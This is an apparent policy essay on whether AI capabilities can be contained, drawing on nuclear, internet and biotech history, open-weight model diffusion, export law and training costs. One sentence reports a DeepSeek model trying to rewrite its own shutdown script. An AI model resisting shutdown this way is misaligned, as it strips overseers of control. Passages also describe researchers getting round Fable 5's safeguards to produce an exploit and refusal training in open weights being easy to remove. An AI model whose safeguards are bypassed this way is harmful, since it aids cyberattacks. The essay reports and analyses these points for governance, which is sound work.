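Scarcity explains less of this record than people often suppose. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012. Of these, 21 overcame the main technical obstacle but never built a weapon. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands can all make fissile material, according to War on the Rocks, but few foreign observers believe they are building bombs.

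The technical obstacle also shrank. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied 21 programmes to build gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp argues that this technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s, because the tools it needed, state of the art in the 1950s, had become ordinary. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* adds that a secret centrifuge programme is enormously difficult to detect, so inspectors cannot count on finding a huge plant. In Toner's thought experiment, making a bomb keeps getting easier until control breaks down, but control has not broken down so far, even though enrichment did get easier.

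Robichaud's explanation is that most governments weighed the costs and benefits of the bomb and decided against it. The United States promised to defend allies that did without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. After India's test, the main exporters agreed to sell listed equipment only under IAEA safeguards. Countries that cheated risked sanctions and sometimes attack, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, grew to include nearly every state and made going without the bomb normal. According to Lavoy, American intelligence officials concluded in 1985 that developing countries' incentives to build the bomb had been weaker than analysts once thought.

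Scarcity still helped, because a government that decided to build a bomb then faced years of slow, conspicuous work. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, describes how this hindered the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan had stolen centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company. The plans were incomplete, described a design Urenco had already abandoned, and lacked the tacit knowledge that engineers learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Pakistan needed six years to finish its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler ones themselves took two years on average. The network also dealt in the same few parts, which helped American and British intelligence follow them. In 2003 the two governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to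 Libya.

The nuclear record is good evidence that a technology within reach of many countries need not spread to all of them, but it is less reassuring about AI. Italy lost little by going without a bomb, because a bomb has no everyday use and Italy had American protection, whereas a country that went without advanced AI would lose something in almost every industry. The number of actors also matters. About two-thirds of the countries that could build the bomb chose not to. If a thousand companies and groups could each build a dangerous model and the same share held back, more than 300 would still go ahead. Theft is also different, because Khan's buyers struggled to turn the drawings and parts they got into working machines, while someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product.

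Robichaud is more hopeful about AI than this comparison suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first, and governments strengthened the system around it over about three decades, after India's test and the discovery of a secret Iraqi programme. Robichaud thinks AI rules could also start weak and improve, with compute as the likely point of control. The analogy depends on how much time governments have to improve the rules. They could take thirty years to strengthen the nuclear rules because few countries were racing to build the bomb.

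### The internet and its middlemen

The internet is open because its designers chose to make it so, though people often cite it as a technology that governments could not control. The engineers who created it in the 1960s and 1970s wanted separate networks of any kind to be able to communicate. In 1974 Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the common rules, or protocols, that make this possible. Engineers have since developed the protocols through documents called Requests for Comments, which are open to anyone. The American government paid for much of the early work and then deliberately withdrew. In 1995 the National Science Foundation stopped funding the internet's backbone network, and private companies took over.

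The government could not easily take that control back. Vermeer describes how the United States later asked the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the technical standards, to change its protocols so that the authorities could lawfully read communications. The task force refused, saying the change would weaken security and privacy. Vermeer sees this history as an example of the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to change when it is new, but by the time people know what harm it does, changing it is slow and expensive. Publishing a model's weights is an extreme case.

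But governments found they could control a good deal without touching the protocols. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu make this case in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). A government may be unable to reach someone who posts from abroad, but it can reach the companies at home that own the cables, connect customers, run search engines or process payments. In 2000 a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo argued that it could not tell where its users were, but experts told the court that it could identify most of them. Yahoo, which had a French subsidiary, soon banned such items from its auctions altogether.

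China's government went much further. It kept the international connections in the hands of a few companies, installed filters there and made Chinese internet firms censor their own users. Goldsmith and Wu argue that a law can work without stopping everyone, since making the forbidden thing inconvenient is often enough. By that standard, China's filtered network is a success even though people with enough skill or patience can get round the filters.

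Hosted models fit this pattern well because the provider is an intermediary that a government can order to act, as the Anthropic shutdown illustrated. A model running on somebody's own computer has no intermediary. The controls also have to achieve different things. The Chinese government gets most of what it wants if most people rarely see forbidden material. Making a model inconvenient to use offers little protection against its helping with a biological attack, because a single determined user may be enough. It would do more to reduce widespread, lower-level harms such as fraud.

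### A treaty without inspectors

Biology is a less familiar comparison than the bomb, but in some ways a microbe is more like a file of model weights than plutonium is. Bacteria multiply, so someone with a small sample can grow as much as their equipment allows. There is no equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards to show when a laboratory becomes dangerous, and the same tanks can grow bacteria for a weapon or a vaccine.

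The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's original sponsors, but it expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time the convention came into force. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir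 Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

For the pessimists, this is the most useful case in the history of arms control. The Soviet Union, one of the two most closely watched states in the world, broke a treaty on a huge scale for well over a decade, and the best evidence came from a defector. The case also counts against Kemp's suggestion that the norms against biological and chemical weapons could serve as a model for nuclear policy. Those norms may well have discouraged other states, but they did not stop the Soviet Union. The case does not show whether inspections would have failed, because nobody tried them.

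Governments later tried to add inspections. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain facilities and accept visits, but the talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheater, and that inspectors might learn secrets from biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Both objections arise because legitimate and illegitimate work look so similar, and an AI company or defence ministry could raise them against inspections of its models.

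### Dangerous papers

Biologists have also had to decide whether to publish work that others could misuse. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a rough substitute for people. An American advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the details, but nobody had a workable way to give them only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In 2012 the board reversed its advice on revised versions of the papers, and both were published in full. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending the manuscript abroad, and it granted him one. The American government had similarly demanded a licence for Bernstein's encryption code.

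The horsepox experiment made physical control of a virus less useful. Officially, smallpox survives in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 2018 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta published an account of building horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments ordered from a commercial supplier, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Smallpox's genetic sequence is public, so guarding the two laboratories no longer guarantees that nobody else can have the virus.

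Neither case was quite equivalent to publishing a model's weights. Evans's laboratory had long experience with pox viruses, and a stranger with the paper would still have had to acquire the skill. The team also needed a company to make the DNA, and such companies can check what customers order. They might well have approved an order from a respected laboratory, but would have been more likely to stop a suspicious one. These obstacles resemble the ones that hampered Khan's customers. Running a downloaded model takes much less expertise.

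### Two moratoriums

Voluntary restraint by scientists has one famous success. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause cancer in people. Leading researchers stopped certain experiments and called on others to do the same. By Vermeer's account, university and industry laboratories all complied. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists, officials and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that the research should continue under specific safety restrictions, and their recommendations soon became part of American guidelines.

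A later generation was less successful with CRISPR, a precise gene-editing tool available from about 2013. Scientists soon called for a moratorium on editing human embryos in ways that children would inherit. In 2018 a Chinese scientist nevertheless announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, from embryos altered to resist HIV. The work broke Chinese rules, and a court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison. Other researchers had known about the project but had not stopped it. When prominent scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, many of their colleagues said it was unnecessary.

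Vermeer attributes the difference to the size of the group and the kind of question. The researchers of the 1970s were a small community and confined themselves to technical questions of safety, on which they could agree. Embryo editing involved more people, more money and ethical disagreements that no experiment could settle. The two moratoriums also differed in that the Asilomar one paused research only briefly and let it resume under restrictions.

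AI is more like the later case because it has many developers, a lot of money is at stake, and experts disagree about how serious the danger is. Vermeer notes that a 2023 open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems did not lead to one, and that many of its signatories ignored it. Vermeer does not rule out a pause that works, but it would probably take a serious incident and an organisation that developers trusted enough to negotiate the terms.

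### RAND's comparison, with AI added

Vermeer's study for RAND compares four technologies on four properties. The last column below is an addition that asks the same questions about AI.

| Property | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering | AI (added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, though experts disagree about how large |
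| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No | Yes at the frontier, falling at any fixed capability level |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes for training frontier models, few for running small open-weight ones |

Two of Vermeer's answers depend on the period considered. Vermeer answers "no" on risk for the internet because its founders did not foresee serious dangers to life or national security. The answer on dual use for genetic engineering is "no" because Vermeer describes policy at the time of Asilomar and leaves out biological weapons. If weapons are included, the answer has to be "yes", since the Soviet weapons programme also used genetic engineering. The "yes" on physical assets for genetic engineering is also more convincing for clinics, which work with patients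 under strict medical rules, than for a secret weapons laboratory.

AI does not match any of the four columns. Frontier training looks most like nuclear technology, and a small open-weight model spreads more like encryption. If such a model is also dangerous, it most resembles biology, including biological weapons, where the risks are high, the barriers are low and treaties have the worst record.

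Vermeer's conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous AI is and how hard it is to develop. If AI is dangerous and takes a lot of resources to develop, Vermeer thinks a nuclear-style system might suit it, but the system would work only if other countries were confident of sharing in the benefits without building their own frontier systems. If AI poses little risk, governments can leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. AI would be hardest to govern if it were both dangerous and easy to develop. Vermeer thinks governments could probably always find some physical asset that gives them some control. But if people can one day easily make dangerous models on general-purpose computers rather than specialised hardware, it may be impossible to control the physical assets effectively.

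For that situation, Vermeer recommends an approach from genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies build agreement on what developers should and should not do, perhaps alongside an international organisation modelled on the World Health Organization. This is a weak remedy for the most dangerous of the three situations. Norms work best on people who care about their standing with colleagues, funders and regulators, and the 2018 case suggests they can fail even then. They would do little to restrain a criminal group. Vermeer acknowledges that agreement may prove impossible on some AI activities.

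Vermeer's condition is about the hardware needed to make a dangerous model. Once a developer publishes such a model's weights, other people may be able to run it on ordinary computers long before they could build one themselves.

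## Can a finished model be kept from spreading?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can control who uses the model, unless someone steals the weights. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses that control, and no government can restore it. Chinese companies now publish models that trail the best hosted ones by about four to seven months on most measures. So when a government restricts a hosted model, a slightly older or weaker one is often already available for anyone to download.

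### Why publication is permanent

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has the entire model. They can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they use it, and share copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after that, but only at the right chokepoints, places that a technology or its users have to pass through. Once the weights are on thousands of private computers, people can run and share them without passing through any chokepoint.

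Most of the safeguards on a hosted model are lost when its weights leave the company's servers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards on one commercial model. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor the conversation and block harmful requests and answers, and the company looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The other safeguards, and the ability to ban a customer, depend on controlling the servers.

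A downloaded model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can change that training. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, says such training is often easy to reverse. When the institute tested recent open-weight models on cyberattack tasks, safeguards barely hindered the tests.

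People who download a model's weights don't get the provider's filters, and have to build their own if they want them. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with the provider's filters on and 40 per cent of the time without them.

A developer also cannot repair copies of a model that others have downloaded. When testers find a flaw in a hosted model, the company updates the version on its servers, and every user gets the fix. An open-weight developer can publish a better version, but the old one stays in circulation, and people who want to exploit the flaw will keep using the old version.

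Ordinary users benefit from this permanence. AISI points out that an open-weight model can run privately, without sending data to the developer, and that the developer cannot change it or withdraw it from a business that relies on it. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. A ban on publishing weights would deny these benefits to many people in order to hinder the few who would misuse the models.

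### What a copy costs

Take a model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. If each one takes up 4 bits, the arithmetic is short:

- Size: 10¹² parameters × 4 bits = 4 × 10¹² bits, or 500 gigabytes (GB).
- Download time at 1 gigabit per second: 4 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.
- Chips with 80 GB of memory needed to hold it: 500 ÷ 80 = 6.25, so at least seven.

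A portable drive can hold 500 GB, and a good office connection can reach 1 gigabit per second. The chips are the expensive part. The model needs at least seven, and possibly more, because it also needs memory for the text it is working on. Kimi K3, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz (2026). At 4 bits each, a copy would still take only a little over three hours to download at that speed and need at least 18 of the same chips.

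Copying a model is therefore nearly free, but running it for many people is not. One set of chips can process only so many requests at a time, so a company or army that wants a model for all its staff needs many sets and the electricity to run them. A copied file gives a small criminal group most of what it needs, since the group can run the model on a few chips or pay a hosting company to do so. AISI estimated that a long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A government that wants to use AI throughout its economy gets much less from the file alone, so controls on chips could still slow it down.

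Small models weaken even the hardware limit. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the performance of frontier models by a year or less. A capability that was dangerous when it appeared at the frontier may still be dangerous a year later, even though frontier models have since improved.

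### Theft and imitation

A thief who copies a model's weights from a developer's servers gets everything the developer would have given away by publishing them. The file's size gives the developer modest protection. Half a terabyte leaving a secure network should be noticeable, and a company can limit how fast data leaves its servers, but a thief has to succeed only once.

A stolen model does not necessarily spread widely, however. A foreign intelligence service that steals a frontier model has good reason to keep it secret, both to hide the theft and to keep the model from its own rivals. One more state would then have the capability, which would do much more damage to a policy meant to keep it from that state than to one meant to keep it from terrorists.

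A developer can imitate a model without having its file. In distillation, the developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic has repeatedly accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' capabilities this way, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The accusation comes from a competitor and does not establish how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation rather than their own research.

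An imitator still needs a capable model to start from, chips to train it, and a way to question the provider's model many times without being noticed. The provider can look for suspicious accounts and close them. But it sells answers and cannot always tell which customers are saving them for training, so keeping the weights on a server protects the weights from being copied better than it protects the model's capabilities.

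### How far behind are the open models?

The lag between hosted and open-weight models determines how much time a government can gain by controlling the hosted ones. AISI measured this lag for cyberattacks. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded novice to requiring an expert. For each open-weight model, it then found the earlier hosted model that did about as well and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

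AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network test less weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. A model may also stall on the network because it cannot keep to a long plan, even if it has the technical skill for the next step.

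AISI warned that this result might not last. In April 2026 two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that it had seen, and no open model had yet matched them. Kimi K3 was an early test of whether an open model would catch up. Shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

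Kimi K3 was therefore well behind, but it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. This suggests that someone who already had a foothold in a small, badly protected company could leave much of the rest of the attack to the model. It does not show that the model could break into a well-run bank, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

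More recent evidence puts the cyber lag near the top of AISI's range. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, by then the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the scores of the best hosted models from six to seven months earlier. The research group Lyptus estimated the lag at about 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These studies use different tasks and models, so the small differences between their estimates don't show whether the gap is growing.

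Epoch AI's latest estimate is that open models trail the best models in general capability by an average of four months. The estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026 and uses an index that combines many standard tests. For each day, Epoch's researchers took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Their standard was lenient, since they counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of repeated estimates from resampled test results. The average lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

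Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. The leading companies also do not always release their best models, and the index excludes models that nobody outside the company can use. When a developer holds back a dangerous model, governments worried about misuse have more warning time.

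Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few months at most was thus a little low, but closer to the truth than any policy that assumes a lag of years. A half-year lag is useful only if people act during it. Another Epoch study from October 2026 gives an example. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for security fixes before all users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, but software companies can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

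Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach that involved OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model immediately and most hospitals don't.

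### Who publishes, and what Beijing wants

The leading open models come from a few Chinese companies, chiefly DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. American companies also publish models, but these have been weaker. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 141 on Epoch's index, against 146 for a model Alibaba had published eleven days earlier, although the margins of error overlap. Even the companies best known for openness withhold some models. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6 Plus on its own servers, and Meta did the same with Muse Spark.

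China's government has praised openness without committing to it. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's next item was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

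In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. A social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster then said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the account also said that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, because the proposed rules cover transfers of the technology and not access to a service. The Straits Times opinion piece *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models but wants it known that it can.

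The companies are growing more cautious as well. On 3 December DeepSeek announced that a model it has cleared for use on its own servers will need separate approval before it can publish the weights. The test includes a comparison with the strongest open model already available and with the leading hosted ones. This makes sense because publishing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already out. But if every developer reasons this way, each can publish a model slightly more capable than the last without any single release looking dangerous.

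The pessimists are right that published models cannot be recalled, but developers may not keep publishing them. Fewer than ten companies produce the strongest open models, and most of them answer to the Chinese government, which has started to build the means to stop them from publishing. If China decided that the next generation was too dangerous to publish, the lag could grow considerably. But a single developer anywhere could undo this by publishing a comparable model.

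The United States has less influence over the supply. According to the legal site Lawfare, the Trump administration has considered trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations wrote to oppose broad restrictions on open models. Liability for hosts would affect ordinary customers, most of whom rent access and do not own the chips, but not foreign hosts or people with a copy at home. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly excludes open models.

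### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the American government showed how completely it could cut off a hosted model. On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got round Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told senior officials about the research, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

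At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

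Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique and thought it exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It warned that the same standard, applied across the industry, would halt nearly all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

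Anthropic later reported that many less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. If it is correct, the order removed a product, but the capability that prompted the order remained available in other models.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted users (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

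Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious ways round its safeguards, and computing power for official testing. Anthropic calls this cooperation voluntary, but agreed to it just after the government had shown that it could take the company's best product off the market in an evening.

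A hosted model, then, can be switched off quickly. The order took effect worldwide within hours because Anthropic controlled the servers that held the weights, and the United States could punish Anthropic. No inspector had to find anything, and governments have less power than this over most dangerous goods.

An open-weight model cannot be switched off, however alarming it turns out to be. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the same letter three days later could have stopped the company from distributing more copies, but it would not have removed those already made. A new classifier would not have helped, because anyone with a copy could have left it out.

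Using the switch also has drawbacks. Axios reported that the shutdown weakened the cyber defences of American allies. A foreign bank that lost its AI supplier on a Friday evening now has a reason to prefer a model that nobody can withdraw. Foreign customers in the 1990s similarly avoided American encryption once they suspected that it had a back door. If Washington uses its power over hosted models more freely, more customers may move to models it cannot control.

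### Is using a model an export?

The June order relied on export law, but lawyers doubted that the law was broad enough to support it. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence, although the order covered every foreign national and did not specify a military use for Fable. An American may also need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States, because the law treats this as a "deemed export". But a deemed export requires releasing the technology, for example by showing someone the source code, and people who send Fable questions receive answers without seeing its weights.

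Officials could reply that access to a model is a kind of release, because a foreign laboratory could reproduce the model's abilities through distillation, by training on enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review calls this argument strained. The Commerce Department's rules do not count potential access as a release, and they exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The department has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A company that had lost access sued on 23 June. In July, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

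The weights themselves are easier to fit into export law because sending them abroad transfers the whole technology. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. The rule exempted any model whose weights were already public. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, so Lutnick could not use it when he wanted to act against Fable.

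*The Open Weight Paradox*, a critical essay, argues that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. Under the exemption for published weights, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a single customer in Brazil, but not to release them to the whole world. The encryption rules similarly allowed a textbook to be exported but not a diskette containing its code. The exemption still had a practical reason, since requiring an export licence would not stop the spread of weights that anyone can download.

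Dropping the rule would have made little difference to the models that worried people most. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each took less than 6 per cent of the compute that would have triggered it, and both came from companies outside the United States. China's proposed controls would supervise transfers of weights but not online access, which is almost the opposite of the June order. That makes sense for a country whose companies are trying to win foreign customers.

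### Are weights speech?

Any American restriction on publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Abundance Institute, which favours open models, argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to the Commerce Department that the amendment limits the government's power over their publication and use. It reasons from the Bernstein case that if source code is speech, then a file of numbers that researchers publish, study and build on should be too, and that requiring a licence to publish it would be a prior restraint.

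An article in Lawfare argues the other side and notes that the withdrawn Bernstein opinion has no legal force, although other judges have often cited it. The stronger objection is that people download weights to run the model. Researchers can study weights with special tools, but hardly anyone downloads them to find out what the developer wanted to express.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* considers this free-speech argument against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Its contributors disagreed about the bill's merits but agreed that the free-speech case against it was weak. Another Lawfare article accepts that legislators can regulate AI systems, but warns that their laws must be precise about what they regulate to survive America's stringent free-speech protections. The weights, the program that runs them, the user's questions and the model's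 answers may each deserve different treatment. For example, a court might well protect the answers people read but still allow limits on the weights.

The June order made the question more urgent. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called for test cases to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are protected expression. Vagle (2026) is more cautious, arguing in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that because it is unclear whether weights are speech, any licensing system should include free-speech protections from the start. Such protections, which the encryption rules lacked, could keep courts from striking down the whole system if weights turned out to be speech, and would place little burden on a government otherwise.

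Even a government that won in court would control only what people publish from its own territory. An American law against publishing dangerous weights would bind OpenAI and Meta, but DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and the Chinese officials who supervise them would still make the decisions about the strongest open models.

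## Do falling training costs put frontier capability in many hands?

A developer can keep its model's weights secure, but it cannot stop others from training an equally good model, and that training gets cheaper every year. Discussions of "the cost of AI" often confuse the rapidly falling cost of reaching a given capability level with the cost of building the best model of the day, which is rising fast because the leading companies keep raising their budgets. More organisations can therefore match last year's models, but most cannot afford to match this year's best.

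### The price of an old capability

Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper for two reasons. Better methods and data reduce the compute a developer needs, and better chips reduce the price of compute. Suppose a capability costs K₀ to train now, the compute needed halves every *a* months, and the price of compute halves every *p* months. After *t* months the same capability will cost:

K(t) = K₀ · 2^(−t/a) · 2^(−t/p)

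Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, with a = 8 and p = 24 (round numbers for illustration). Because 1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6, the cost halves every six months. After three years, it has halved six times, to $100 million ÷ 64, or about $1.6 million.

Some real cases come close to this rate. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the cost of training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year.

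Pessimists extend the same curve further. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. This matches the fourfold annual rate continued for five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Kembery calculates that by 2029 someone could train a model as good as the best of 2024 for the price of a family car.

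### How far behind is a poorer rival?

The formula shows when an old capability becomes affordable, but by then the leaders have moved on. Effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it, helps show how far behind a poorer rival will be. Suppose the leaders' training budgets grow 2.4-fold a year and each dollar buys four times as much effective compute as it did the year before, as in the example above. Their effective compute then grows 2.4 × 4 = 9.6-fold a year.

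A rival that always spends a tenth as much, with equally good methods, has a tenth of the leaders' effective compute. It therefore matches the level the leaders reached L years earlier, where:

9.6^L = 10, so L = log 10 ÷ log 9.6 ≈ 1.02 years

The rival is about a year behind, but it has to raise its budget 2.4-fold every year to stay there. An organisation with a fixed budget, such as a university group, gets four times as much effective compute each year. It could train much better models every year and still fall another four to five months behind the frontier each time.

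The latest estimates suggest faster change. According to Epoch AI, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Dividing compute growth by cost growth suggests that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute each year, so the price of compute halves about every 23 months, close to the illustrative 24.

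The other input is much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. The table applies the two formulas to these figures.

| Assumptions | Cost of a $100 million capability after three years | Lag of a rival spending a tenth as much |
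|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figures above | $1.6 million | 12 months |
| Epoch AI's cost and compute trends, compute needed falls 2-fold a year | $4.3 million | 12 months |
| Same trends, 10-fold a year | $34,000 | 7 months |
| Same trends, 50-fold a year | under $300 | 5 months |

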